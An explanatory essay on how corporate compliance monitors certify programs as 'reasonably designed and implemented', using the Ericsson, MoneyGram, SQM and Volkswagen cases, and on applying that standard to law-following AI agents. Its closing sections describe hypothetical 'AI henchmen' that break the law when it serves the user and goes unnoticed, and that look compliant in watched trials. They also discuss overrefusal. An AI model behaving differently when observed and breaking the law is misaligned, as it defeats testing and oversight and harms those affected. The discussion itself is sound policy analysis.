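# Monitor certification that a compliance program is "reasonably designed and implemented", and its use as a standard for law-following AI agents

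## How a corporate monitorship works and how it ends

A corporate compliance monitor is an independent outsider who reviews a company's compliance program for a fixed term after the company settles a case with the government. The program consists of the written policies, accounting controls, training, channels for reporting suspicions, and discipline that the company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking by its own people. The company pays the monitor, but the monitor reports to both the company and the government. Near the end of the term, the monitor certifies whether the program is "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations. Lawyers call the arrangement, from appointment to final report, a monitorship.

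*Compliance Monitors*, a set of webcast slides by Diamant, Stokes and colleagues from the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists the US Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Environmental Protection Agency and the World Bank among the many authorities that use monitors. Justice Department monitorships typically last from a year and a half to five years, and three years is a common term. A World Bank monitorship of the engineering company SNC-Lavalin was set to run for ten years.

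### Why prosecutors settle with companies

Under US law a company answers for crimes that its officers, employees and agents commit in the course of its business, so prosecutors can charge the company itself. But a conviction also hurts employees and shareholders who took no part in the crime. Justice Department guidance therefore lets prosecutors hold off on prosecuting if the company agrees to certain terms. Typically it must admit the facts, pay a penalty, cooperate in investigations of individuals and reform its compliance program. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020), prosecutors deciding on charges also weigh how adequate and effective the program was at the time of the crime and is at the time of their decision.

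The settlement can take three forms, and Morford (2008) set the terminology for them in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file formal charges and the agreement with a court, then drop the charges if the company keeps its promises. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors file no charges, and the two sides keep the agreement themselves instead of filing it with a court. A plea agreement ends in a formal conviction.

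A company under a DPA has strong reasons to comply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Telefonaktiebolaget LM Ericsson Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) settled a case against the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which forbids bribing foreign officials and requires accurate books. Ericsson admitted to bribery in Djibouti and to false books or weak controls in Djibouti and four other countries. It agreed that prosecutors could use its admissions at trial if they decided it had broken the agreement, and it promised never to contradict those admissions in public. In Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors*, a two-time monitor named Ray recalls "very little pushback to my work plans and requests", which he attributes to the threat of a trial.

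Most settlements don't involve a monitor. According to JD Supra, Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in October 2018 that about one in three corporate resolutions over the previous five years had involved a monitor. Morford says the typical company that needs one lacks an effective compliance program or has yet to build the necessary controls. A company that has closed the business where the crime happened may not need a monitor.

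Prosecutors can decide to impose a monitor because a company's compliance program is still untested, and part of the monitor's job is then to test it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2016) with the drug maker Teva, prosecutors credited the company with the departure of at least 15 employees involved in the misconduct, better anti-corruption training and a new compliance audit group. They still imposed a monitor because many of the improvements were recent and untested. Ericsson received a monitor for nearly the same reason.

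### The Morford memorandum

Craig Morford, then Acting Deputy Attorney General, issued his memorandum under pressure in March 2008. It had just emerged that a company would pay John Ashcroft, a former Attorney General, between $28 million and $52 million for eighteen months as its monitor, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOJ Establishes Guidelines for Corporate Monitors; Congress Remains Skeptical* (2008). Until then, prosecutors had chosen monitors under very few constraints. Morford's guidance came out on the eve of a congressional hearing at which Ashcroft was due to testify, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

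Under the memorandum's nine principles, a monitor is not an employee or agent of the company, nor an agent of the government, and the company may not take legal advice from the monitor. The monitor's main task is to assess whether the company is keeping the terms of the agreement meant to make repeat misconduct less likely. Morford expects this to include evaluating the compliance program in most cases. He wants to know whether the company has both adopted a program and put it into effect, since a good design that nobody carries out will not lower the risk.

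Morford also limits the monitor's role. A monitorship is not a punishment, and the monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to address the risk of recurrence. The monitor may need to understand past misconduct but has no mandate to investigate it. Morford leaves the design of the compliance program to the company because its officers and directors are responsible for its conduct, and the monitor is not accountable to the company's shareholders.

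The company can therefore turn down a recommendation. If it does, the company, the monitor, or both should report the refusal and the company's reasons to the government, which may consider this when judging whether the company has met its obligations.

Morford bases the length of the agreement on how serious and widespread the misconduct was, whether senior managers took part, how large the company is, and how far its remedial work has progressed. Most agreements should let the government extend the monitor's term if the company has not met its obligations by the scheduled end, because the risk of repeated misconduct has not fallen. They should also let the government end the monitorship early if the company can show a change in circumstances that removes the need for a monitor. Morford's two examples are a company that has left the line of business in question and one that has merged with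 another whose compliance program is already effective. Both are changes in the business itself, and neither involves quick progress on the compliance program.

The memorandum is internal guidance and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. The Justice Department has since revised its policy on monitors several times, most recently toward fewer and cheaper monitorships. The *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) still incorporates Morford's guidance.

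### Three years with a monitor

An attachment to Ericsson's agreement sets out a detailed schedule for the monitorship, starting with nomination. Ericsson had 45 business days to propose three candidates and rank them. Each candidate had to certify in writing that he or she had not worked for the company in the previous two years and had no interest in it. Ericsson had to certify that it would not hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ended, a year longer than Morford's minimum. Prosecutors then chose at their sole discretion, and could reject all three and ask for more.

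Under the Criminal Division's 2018 procedure, as Diamant and colleagues describe it, prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one. A standing committee, the Assistant Attorney General and the Office of the Deputy Attorney General must then each approve the choice. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) also provides for cases in which prosecutors only recommend a candidate and the court or its Probation Office selects the monitor.

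The parties in the Ericsson case hoped to finish the selection within 60 calendar days, which was optimistic, since 45 business days is already about nine weeks, or 63 days. The three-year term began in June 2020, when Ericsson engaged Andreas Pohlmann of Pohlmann & Company (Ericsson, 2020), six months after prosecutors had filed the charges. The delay did not shorten the monitoring, because the three years ran from the day the company retained the monitor.

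Pohlmann first had to write a work plan, due within 60 days, listing the activities he intended and the documents he wanted. The company and the prosecutors each had 30 days to comment, and the prosecutors settled any dispute. The first review had to start within 120 days of his engagement.

A monitor gathers information mainly by reading documents, watching procedures at sample sites, interviewing people inside and outside the company, and testing the program. A monitor who has confidence in the company's own audits and studies may also rely on them. Under Ericsson's agreement, the monitor was to focus on areas of risk, such as countries with a corruption problem, agents and joint ventures, and gifts and travel for foreign officials. The monitor did not have to review every business line or market in full.

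The scale of this work varies widely. Ray toured overseas plants with a team of up to four accountants and lawyers, and he spoke to everyone from the chairman to the most junior sales staff. The four-year monitorship of the German company Siemens was much larger. It began in 2008, after a bribery case involving about $1.4 billion in payments to officials. F. Joseph Warin, who helped to present the Gibson Dunn slides, was appointed alongside the monitor, Theo Waigel. Each year the team submitted a work plan, spent four to eight months on fieldwork, reported in October and then met the authorities. Over the four years, it carried out standard reviews of operations in 20 countries and narrower ones in 19 more, with 35 to 40 auditors. Monitors work from a sample, which is small in a large company. The Siemens team met 0.83% of the company's employees outside manufacturing.

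After the first review, the monitor sends the company's board and the prosecutors a report with recommendations. Ericsson had 180 days to adopt them all, except any it objected to within the first 60 days as unduly burdensome, unlawful, impractical, too expensive or otherwise unwise. For each objection, it had to propose another way of reaching the same goal. Ericsson and the monitor then had 45 days to negotiate, and if they could not agree, Ericsson had to consult the prosecutors. It did not have to carry out a contested recommendation while the prosecutors considered it, but they could eventually count the refusal against the company.

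Two follow-up reviews repeat the cycle with shorter deadlines. If everyone uses all the allotted time and the company receives each report the day the monitor issues it, the timetable under Ericsson's agreement is as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day after engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor submits the first work plan | 60 days from engagement | 60 |
| First review begins | 120 days from engagement | 120 |
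| Monitor issues the first report | 180 days from the start of the review | 300 |
| Company adopts the recommendations it does not contest | 180 days from the report | 480 |
| First follow-up review begins | 180 days from the first report | 480 |
| Monitor issues the first follow-up report | 120 days from the start of the review | 600 |
| Second follow-up review begins | 120 days from the previous report | 720 |
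| Monitor issues the second follow-up report | 120 days from the start of the review | 840 |
| Company adopts the last uncontested recommendations | 120 days from the report | 960 |
| Monitor certifies | 75 days before the term ends | about 1,020 |
| Term ends | three years from engagement | about 1,095 |

On this schedule, changes made after the first report could be about eighteen months old when the monitor certifies the program, but changes made after the last report could be only two months old. Two months is a short time to test a new control, especially since the lack of testing was a reason for appointing a monitor.

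Other agreements space the work differently. In a sample schedule from Diamant and colleagues, the monitor reports after six months, again a year later, and a third time a year after that, so the required work ends about six months before the term does. The monitor certifies with the second report, halfway through the term, and again with the third. Some settlements are hybrids, in which a monitor typically serves for eighteen months and the company then reports on itself for another eighteen.

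A monitor may discover new misconduct during the monitorship. Ericsson's monitor had to report signs of possible bribery or false accounts to the company's general counsel, chief compliance officer or audit committee, and could also tell the prosecutors. If the signs involved senior management or obstruction of justice, the agreement favored reporting directly to the prosecutors. Once he believed that misconduct had occurred, he had to report it immediately and only to the prosecutors, who would decide with him when to inform the company.

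### Certification and the end of the case

At least 75 days before the end of the term, Ericsson's monitor had to give prosecutors a final report on what the company had fixed and whether the fixes would last. He also had to certify whether the program was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations of the FCPA and other anti-corruption laws. The word "whether" means that he could refuse to certify the program. Certification does not guarantee that no one in the company will break the law, and Diamant and colleagues warn their clients not to read it that way.

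The certification does not bind the government. Under the 2019 agreement, prosecutors "may consider" it when they assess the program, but they have sole discretion to decide whether the company has met its obligations, whether to extend the agreement and the monitorship (by up to a year in total), whether to end both early, and whether the company has committed a breach that justifies prosecution. In practice, the certification may matter more than that wording suggests. Ericsson described it as a requirement for ending the monitorship, according to Compliance Week, and a company whose monitor had refused to certify would find it hard to argue against an extension.

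The company's executives also sign certifications, separate from the monitor's. Ericsson's chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify, on the day the deferral expired, that the company had disclosed everything it had promised to disclose, and a false statement could itself be a crime. The Criminal Division now also requires company leaders to certify that the compliance program is reasonably designed to prevent a recurrence, whether or not the company has a monitor.

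If the company has kept its promises, the DPA expires and prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charges. In Ericsson's agreement, they undertook to do this within six months of expiry and to seek dismissal "with prejudice", which means they could not bring the charges again. The court does not review the monitor's work or decide whether the program is any good. Under an NPA, there are no charges to dismiss because prosecutors never filed any. The monitorship of the telecommunications company VEON, formerly VimpelCom, ran roughly to plan. VEON entered into a DPA over bribes in Uzbekistan in 2016 and announced its monitor's certification in October 2019, according to the law firm Willkie.

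In Ericsson's own case, however, the Justice Department told the company in October 2021 that it had breached the agreement by failing to provide certain documents and facts. Because of the breach, Ericsson agreed to plead guilty to the two charges that the DPA had deferred. The IRS's *Ericsson to plead guilty and pay over 206 million dollars* lists the other terms as an additional penalty of about $207 million, probation until June 2024 and one more year with the monitor. Pohlmann then certified the program, and the monitorship ended in June 2024 after four years, as Radical Compliance's *Ericsson Exits Monitorship* (2024) reports. The conviction and the certification are consistent because the prosecutors assessed whether Ericsson had been candid with them, while the monitor assessed whether its anti-corruption program was reasonable.

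### The same problem with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, and that plans and adapts on its own. A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The term "law-following AI" also refers to the proposal that the law should require this design in certain settings. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that the proposal needs a way to determine whether a given agent is sufficiently law-following. One candidate is the monitor's certificate, an outsider's signed judgment, after a period of inspection, that an organization has taken reasonable steps to keep its people within the law. The question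 is whether anyone could responsibly sign a similar statement about an AI agent.

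## What "reasonably designed and implemented" requires

Prosecutors word the certificate differently from one settlement to another, so what a monitor asserts by signing it varies too. Anyone who wants a similar certificate for AI agents would have to choose among these versions.

### The clause in three settlements

In a 2012 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the money-transfer company MoneyGram admitted that it had aided wire fraud and willfully failed to run an effective program against money laundering. Swindlers had tricked people into sending money, and some of MoneyGram's agents, the independent shops that pay out transfers, had helped them collect it. The Department required a monitor to certify whether the company's program was "reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent" fraud and money laundering. The program also had to satisfy the Bank Secrecy Act,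 which requires financial companies to guard against money laundering.

SQM, a Chilean chemicals and mining company, settled a case under the FCPA. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the company admitted paying about $14.75 million to politicians and people connected to them, without effective accounting controls. Its monitor could certify the program only if he or she believed it met the same test for violations of the anti-corruption laws and was also "functioning effectively".

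Volkswagen took on a monitor, Larry Thompson, under a 2017 plea agreement over vehicle emissions. He had to assess whether the company's programs for complying with anti-fraud and environmental laws were "reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations", according to *Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship in Volkswagen AG Emissions Proceedings*, an announcement by Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm that worked on the monitorship.

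| Company | Laws covered | Purpose of the program | Must the program also work? | When the monitor certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoneyGram | Fraud, money laundering, Bank Secrecy Act | "detect and prevent", and "comply" | Not mentioned | At each yearly follow-up review |
| SQM | Anti-corruption laws | "detect and prevent" | Yes: "functioning effectively" | From 90 days after the follow-up report |
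| Volkswagen | Anti-fraud and environmental laws | "prevent and detect" | Not mentioned | At the end of the monitorship |
| Ericsson | FCPA and other anti-corruption laws | "prevent and detect" | Not mentioned | At least 75 days before the term ends |

The words "functioning effectively" might matter, though the order of "prevent" and "detect" probably doesn't. If the words add a requirement, a company can reasonably design and implement a program that doesn't function effectively, and the monitors of MoneyGram and Ericsson could have certified such a program. A lawyer could reply that a control that doesn't function hasn't really been implemented, so the words only spell out what "implemented" already means. Nothing in the agreements shows which reading is correct.

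MoneyGram's monitor had to evaluate the "effectiveness" of the company's controls during the monitorship, as Diamant and colleagues note, but the certificate did not have to mention it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Amended Unopposed Motion to Dismiss the Criminal Information with Prejudice* (2021) describes the certificate, which the monitor gave on April 20, 2021, in almost the same words as the 2012 clause. As evidence that fraud had fallen, prosecutors cited MoneyGram's own reports.

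A certificate also covers only the laws named in the clause. Willkie's *MoneyGram announces end of DPA* (2021) notes that the announcement came just weeks after a MoneyGram subsidiary had settled allegations of 359 apparent violations of US sanctions laws. The settlement didn't contradict the certificate, because the monitor had certified a program against fraud and money laundering. But a customer or investor who heard only that MoneyGram had a certified compliance program could easily have assumed that the certificate covered sanctions too.

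Companies can also make the standard less clear when they announce the result. Volkswagen said in a statement carried by Automotive World that Thompson had certified the company's commitment to implement a program "that will prevent and detect violations". Without the word "reasonably", this reads as a promise about results.

### What the words ask of a company

"Reasonably" ties the standard to the company's circumstances. Prosecutors consider a company's size, industry, geographic footprint and regulatory landscape when they judge its program, so a reasonable program for a small exporter may be a poor one for a bank. The word also means that the company doesn't have to do everything possible. Under their own manual, prosecutors are to consider whether a program is "adequately designed for maximum effectiveness", a more demanding test that few programs could pass if it were applied literally.

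An attachment to SQM's agreement lists some of what "designed" requires. SQM had to put a senior executive in charge of the program, with authority to report directly to the board or internal audit. It had to base its policies on an assessment of its own bribery risks and review those policies at least once a year. It also had to train people in positions exposed to bribery risk, document its checks on agents and business partners, give employees a way to report suspicions, and discipline violators regardless of rank. A monitor can verify most of this from documents.

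It is harder to see whether a company has implemented a design. At MoneyGram before 2009, for example, managers kept the design from working. From as early as 2003, the fraud department kept a database of complaints against each agent and regularly recommended cutting off the worst. But sales executives could veto the recommendations, and usually did. In March 2007 the department asked for the immediate closure of 32 Canadian outlets that the company's own anti-money-laundering director called "the worst of the worst". Senior officers discussed the request and closed none of them. Complaints from the United States and Canada rose from about 1,575 in 2004 to about 19,614 in 2008. Someone who inspected only the database and the department's procedures would have found much of a sensible program.

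SQM's history shows why the clause needs both "prevent" and "detect". In 2014 the company's internal auditors identified six vendors with "high risk" connections to politicians, and the board received a summary of the findings. Although the auditors had detected the problem, the payments continued for another six months. SQM stopped paying one politician's son around September 2014 and began paying the same politician's aide around October.

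### Program standards and conduct standards

In all these clauses, "to detect and prevent" states the program's purpose. The monitor certifies that the company chose sensible means to that end and put them to use. This is a program standard because it applies to those means, whatever violations occurred. Under a conduct standard, the examiner would count the violations and compare the number with a stated limit.

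In March 2007, MoneyGram's fraud department proposed that the company drop any agent with 15 fraud complaints in three months, 20 in six months or 40 in a year. The sales side blocked the proposal, but in November 2008 it accepted a rule to drop only agents that accounted for more than one percent of all fraud complaints worldwide. With about 27,000 complaints that year, an agent could collect some 270 before losing the contract, nearly seven times the proposed annual limit. The company did not enforce even this rule consistently until April 2009.

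A conduct standard is attractive because applying it only requires counting violations. But the result depends on who sets the limit and how many violations come to light, and an interested party can set a limit that almost nobody will exceed. MoneyGram received 1,733 complaints about outlets run by James Ugoh, a Toronto agent, with reported losses of just over $3.3 million. The outlets took in more than $27.8 million from the United States between January 2005 and February 2009, and he said nearly all of it came from fraud. If he was right, the complaints covered only about an eighth of the money.

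The two standards partly overlap, because some laws make a bad program a violation in itself. MoneyGram was charged with failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program, and SQM with failing to keep adequate accounting controls. A company can break these laws even if nobody launders money through it or bribes an official. For bribery and fraud themselves, though, the standards remain distinct. A monitor can certify a program even if someone at the company has paid a bribe, or refuse to certify it even if nobody has.

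### The source of the phrase

The phrase very probably comes from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when setting punishments. Under section 8B2.1 and the fine rules that refer to it, a convicted company can receive a lower fine if it had an effective compliance program when the crime took place. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013) defines this as a program that is "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced" so that it is "generally effective" at preventing or detecting crimes. Failure to prevent or detect the crime at issue "does not necessarily mean" that the program falls short.

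The U.S. Sentencing Commission had used nearly the same definition in a note to its commentary before it moved the criteria into their own guideline in 2004. It said it did this to emphasize the importance of compliance programs (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2004). It also made the requirements stricter and gave boards and executives more responsibility.

The guideline has to allow for one failure, because every company being sentenced has committed at least one crime. If a single crime disproved the program, no company could qualify for the lower fine. The monitor's clause doesn't have to allow for a failure, since a company may well get through a monitorship without a new violation. Lawyers still read the same allowance into it, which is sensible, because even a very good program will miss something in a company with tens of thousands of employees.

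Prosecutors also left two of the guideline's terms out of the monitor's clause. Omitting "enforced" probably changes little, because a monitor reviews discipline anyway. Omitting "generally effective" matters more, because that phrase, though vague, requires the program to succeed most of the time. Read literally, the clauses for MoneyGram, Volkswagen and Ericsson contain the guideline's standard for effort but not its standard for results. SQM's clause does include a standard for results, in the words "functioning effectively".

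The gap may be smaller in practice, because a monitor who found that a program failed most of the time would be unlikely to call it reasonable. The omission matters when a program catches some violations and misses others, and the monitor has to decide how many misses are too many.

### Prosecutors' three questions

The guidance written for prosecutors on how to judge compliance programs is the closest thing to an official interpretation of the standard. Monitors also have good reason to follow it. For example, SQM's monitorship could end based on the certification only after prosecutors had approved the monitor's report.

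The guidance has three main questions: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors take good faith to mean that the program is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". The U.S. Department of Justice kept these questions when it revised the guidance in September 2024.

The question about design corresponds to "designed", and the question about good faith to "implemented". MoneyGram's fraud department would have failed the good-faith question because it had the data but lacked the authority. Only SQM's clause has an obvious counterpart to the question of whether the program works in practice. A monitor who uses the guidance will therefore look for results even where the settlement doesn't mention them.

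Under each heading, the U.S. Department of Justice suggests more specific questions. In the 2020 version, prosecutors ask whether a company spends too much time policing low-risk areas while neglecting questionable payments to consultants. They ask whether the company has tested employees on what they learned in training and tested its hotline by following a report from start to finish. For sales agents and other third parties, they ask whether the contract describes the services, whether the agent performs them, and whether the pay matches the going rate for that work in that industry and region.

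These questions show a monitor what to examine but don't set a standard for an adequate answer. For example, prosecutors ask how a company has measured the effectiveness of its training, but they don't specify a required score. The 2020 guidance rejects any "rigid formula" and describes its own questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula". Prosecutors may also credit a program that concentrates on high-risk transactions "even if it fails to prevent an infraction".

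### The missing numbers

The settlements specify almost none of what a statistician would want to know before certifying a compliance program: how large a sample to draw, how confident to be in the result, what failure rate to accept, how long the controls must have run before the test, and how long the certificate should hold afterward.

The monitors at MoneyGram and SQM, like Ericsson's, could work from samples. Neither agreement sets a sample size, confidence level or tolerable failure rate for the monitor's reviews.

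Galeotti tells prosecutors to consider whether new controls have been in place "long enough to demonstrate that they are working". He doesn't say how long that is, and his instruction is about whether to appoint a monitor, not about the monitor's certificate. The timetable in SQM's agreement makes the problem worse. The company had up to 120 days after the follow-up report to carry out the monitor's recommendations, but the monitor was to decide on certification after 90. On a literal reading, the monitor could certify a program while the company still had a month to finish changing it. The monitor then had up to 60 days to write the certification report, and could use that time to check the last changes, but not to watch them run for long.

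Volkswagen's monitorship was more cautious. The company had more than 100 processes to evaluate, and the authorities extended the monitorship to allow more time. In Volkswagen's announcement, Thompson said the extension would help ensure a "high quality, reliable testing regime that can lead to certification". Neither he nor the company said what test results would be good enough for certification.

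The agreements are almost as vague about how long a certificate lasts. MoneyGram's monitor had to certify at each of at least four yearly reviews, which suggests that a certificate was good for about a year, but no review was due after the last one. SQM's monitor had to add an assessment of how sustainable the company's improvements were, but did not have to say how far into the future the assessment applied.

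Consultants who advise executives on the executives' own certifications haven't found an official benchmark either. StoneTurn, a consultancy, recommends that executives choose a framework and criteria themselves, then evaluate both the design of their controls and how well the controls operate.

Prosecutors set numerical requirements when they want to. In 2018 they required MoneyGram to review each fraud complaint within 30 days and to check identification for every transaction. The earlier identification rule had applied only to payouts of $900 or more. These requirements specify what the company must do, but not how much fraud may remain.

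One likely reason is that a settlement allowing even one corrupt payment in a thousand would look like a license to bribe. A uniform limit would also fit some companies badly, since a failure rate that is harmless in approving hotel bills may be disastrous in approving payments to a minister's relatives. But these objections apply mainly to limits on crime. They are weaker against a limit on control failures, such as missing approvals, and weaker still against requiring the monitor to state the sample size and confidence level. Without that requirement, readers of a certificate cannot tell how thoroughly the monitor checked.

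### Six failures in 200 payments

An invented example shows how much the missing numbers matter. A company pays foreign sales agents about 10,000 times a year. Companies often pay bribes through such agents, so a compliance officer must approve every payment in advance, after checking the contract, the proof of work and the price. Seven months after the rule took effect, a monitor draws 200 payments at random from that period and finds 6 made without proper approval. All six seem to have paid for real work at a normal price. The company's internal auditors had already caught four, and nobody had noticed the other two.

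The failure rate in the sample is 3%, which would mean about 300 unapproved payments a year. But because the sample is only 200, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 110 to 640 payments a year.

Adams, a careful monitor, certifies the program. The approval rule addresses the company's main risk, and staff followed it for 97% of the sampled payments. The auditors caught most of the lapses, and no money seems to have gone astray. Adams thinks this is what "generally effective" means, and that few companies would meet a stricter test.

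Baker is just as careful and refuses to certify the program. Advance approval is the company's main safeguard against bribes paid through agents, and it was missing six times. Any of those payments could have been a bribe, and it was luck that none was. The auditors missed a third of the failures. The rule has been in force for less than a year, so nobody knows whether staff will still follow it when they are rushing to meet annual sales targets.

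They could disagree even if they had agreed beforehand to accept a true failure rate below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a random sample of 200 would still contain six or fewer failures about 12% of the time. Six failures are therefore few enough if Adams wants to be 80% confident that the rate is below the limit, but if Baker wants to be 95% confident, Baker could accept no more than four.

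Few monitors would draw a random sample like this, because those who follow a risk-based approach look hardest where bribes are most likely. Six failures among 200 payments in the riskiest countries would probably overstate the failure rate for the whole company. But if all six came from one country that supplied only 20 of the payments, the monitor should worry about that country even though the other 180 passed.

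Neither monitor has misread the clause, but some findings should stop both from certifying. Suppose a regional sales director can waive the approval, has done so for two of the six payments, and overruled the compliance officer who objected. The people the program is meant to control could then override it, as they once could at MoneyGram. A low failure rate would not justify certification, because it would show only how often the director had chosen to use that power.

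Or suppose the chief executive pays some agents from a separate budget that never goes through approval. SQM's chief executive had a discretionary fund of about $3.3 million in 2008 and $5.7 million in 2014, and the improper payments came out of it. A monitor who sampled 200 payments from the ordinary system could find no failures and still have no basis for a certificate, because the sample would not include any payments from the separate budget.

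A proven bribe, however, would not automatically rule out a certificate. If the company caught it quickly, punished the people responsible and fixed the weakness that allowed it, Adams and perhaps even Baker could treat it as evidence that the program works. Under a conduct standard that allowed no violations, that company would fail, while the company whose sales director could waive approvals would pass until someone found a bribe.

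### Executives who certify the program

Company executives now sign a statement much like the monitor's. *Proposed DOJ Certification Requirements Signal Increased Post-Resolution Compliance Program Scrutiny* (Lammers, Gosselink-Ulep and Christensen, 2022) reported that Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, was considering requiring one. At the end of a settlement, the chief executive and the chief compliance officer would certify that the program was reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent violations of the relevant law "and is functioning effectively". The SQM clause uses the same words.

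Before then, executives usually certified something else. At MoneyGram in May 2021, the same two officers certified that the company had fulfilled its obligations under the agreement. The monitor had certified the program itself three weeks earlier.

Galeotti's 2025 memorandum describes a version in which company leaders certify "under penalty of law" that the company has implemented an effective program "reasonably designed to prevent the recurrence of the misconduct". This is narrower than Polite's wording because it concerns a repeat of the original misconduct and does not mention detection. It is at least as demanding about results as the monitor's usual certificate, since the leaders certify that the program is effective.

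Galeotti also uses the certification as a reason for appointing fewer monitors. Prosecutors must consider what a monitor would add beyond it, and he thinks it gives leaders "powerful incentives" to keep the company to its agreement. He has a point, because executives can fix a bad program, while a monitor can only recommend changes. But executives who certify a program are judging their own work. Lammers and colleagues note that a monitor's certificate follows two to three years of intense review and testing, which would reassure the executives who sign after it. Without a monitor, executives may need to arrange their own tests and performance measures before they sign. StoneTurn advises them to collect certifications, backed by evidence, from the managers below them. This spreads the responsibility, but the chief executive then relies on people who have an incentive to report good news.

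US investment advisers have to meet a similar standard even when they are not under a settlement. The SEC's compliance rule, Rule 206(4)-7, requires registered advisers to adopt and implement written policies "reasonably designed to prevent" violations of the Investment Advisers Act, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer. It does not require an outside certifier or a signed certificate for the government. An adviser with inadequate policies breaks the rule even if no client has lost money, so the firm bears the risk of misjudging what is reasonable.

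An executive who knowingly signs a false statement for prosecutors can face criminal charges, but one who makes an honest mistake generally does not. Because "reasonably" is so vague, it is hard to prove that a signer knew the statement was false. An executive in Adams's position would be fairly safe certifying the program after seeing the six failures, but not after learning about the sales director's waivers.

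A monitor who lies to prosecutors runs a similar criminal risk. But SQM's agreement contains no penalty for a monitor who honestly certifies a program that later fails, and the likely harm is to the monitor's reputation and chances of future work. A monitor who wrongly refuses to certify mainly harms the company. If prosecutors agreed with the refusal, SQM would have to pay for another year of monitoring. Prosecutors could also end the monitorship without a certificate if they decided this served the interests of justice.

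## The case for certifying an AI agent's design and safeguards

No one appears to have proposed a certificate for AI agents that uses the monitor's exact words. The nearest proposals are for a test that agents must pass before deployment, a duty of care on their developers, audits of internal controls, and a written argument that a system is safe. Together they make most of the case for a program standard, under which a certifier would assess whether an agent's developer and user had taken reasonable steps to keep it from breaking the law.

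### Law-following as a condition of deployment

In the 2025 Fordham Law Review article *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents to be law-following in high-stakes settings, above all in government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever doing so serves the user and seems safe.

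They don't think lawsuits after the event are enough. Lawbreaking by an agent may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, some defendants can't pay, and immunity rules protect governments and officials. So in some high-stakes settings they would require each agent to be tested first, and allow its deployment only if it achieved "some minimal score".

A minimal score is closer to a conduct standard than to a program standard. But some of the article's other suggestions fit a program standard well. One is a duty on developers to take "reasonable care" to ensure that an agent is law-following. Another, meant for private companies, is a written framework of the precautions a developer plans to take. The article also describes hypothetical AI chips that would run an agent only if a private or governmental body had certified it as law-following. It doesn't specify what that body would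 have to find, and a standard like the monitor's is one option.

The henchman is also a reason to look beyond the score. A competent henchman avoids offenses that people could easily detect and trace to its user, because these would cost the user money. In a closely watched trial, its record might look just like that of a law-following agent. The two behave differently when lawbreaking would profit the user and nobody would notice, and a count of known violations is least informative in those cases. A certifier who examines the design can at least ask what the developer trained the agent to do in that situation, and whether anything outside the agent would stop it. It is harder to find out whether the training worked, and testing can show this only in part.

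### Why not demand zero violations?

The law is often unclear until a court has ruled, which makes it hard for a certifier to avoid arguing about what is reasonable by requiring that the agent never break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to decide a doubtful case. It could rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to "radically unorthodox" conclusions. Or it could predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Prediction is little help with rules that bind the executive branch but are unlikely to reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally.

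Even an excellent agent could fail a zero-violation test in most years. Suppose an agent faces 100 doubtful legal questions a year, each answer has an independent 95% chance of being right, and every wrong answer leads to a violation. The chance of a year without violations is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 37%.

The agent could pass by refusing every doubtful order, or even every order. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop that developers already have to avoid this "overrefusal", because it makes a system less useful without making anyone safer. For example, an agent that refused every order for road salt would prevent illegal purchases but leave the county without salt.

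Perfect obedience might be undesirable even if developers could achieve it. The proceedings compare it with perfect enforcement, in which the authorities catch every violation. People often resent such enforcement, even of laws they support. Examples cited at the workshop include AI cameras that caught 590 people without seatbelts in Devon and Cornwall, and a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it generated millions in fines. Automated monitoring of every website under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, could likewise lead to rarely enforced rules being applied more aggressively than legislators ever intended. The proceedings conclude that agents should probably not obey many laws "perfectly". The Fordham article adds that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

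This argument supports the program standard less than it might seem to. A company's compliance program is built on the assumption that some employees will break the law, but it doesn't permit them to. Under the perfect-enforcement argument, an agent would be permitted to disregard some rules, and a certifier could hardly call it reasonably designed to prevent violations that it is free to commit. The argument is also weakest in government, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want certification, because a government agent doesn't need the discretion to, for example, rig a bid.

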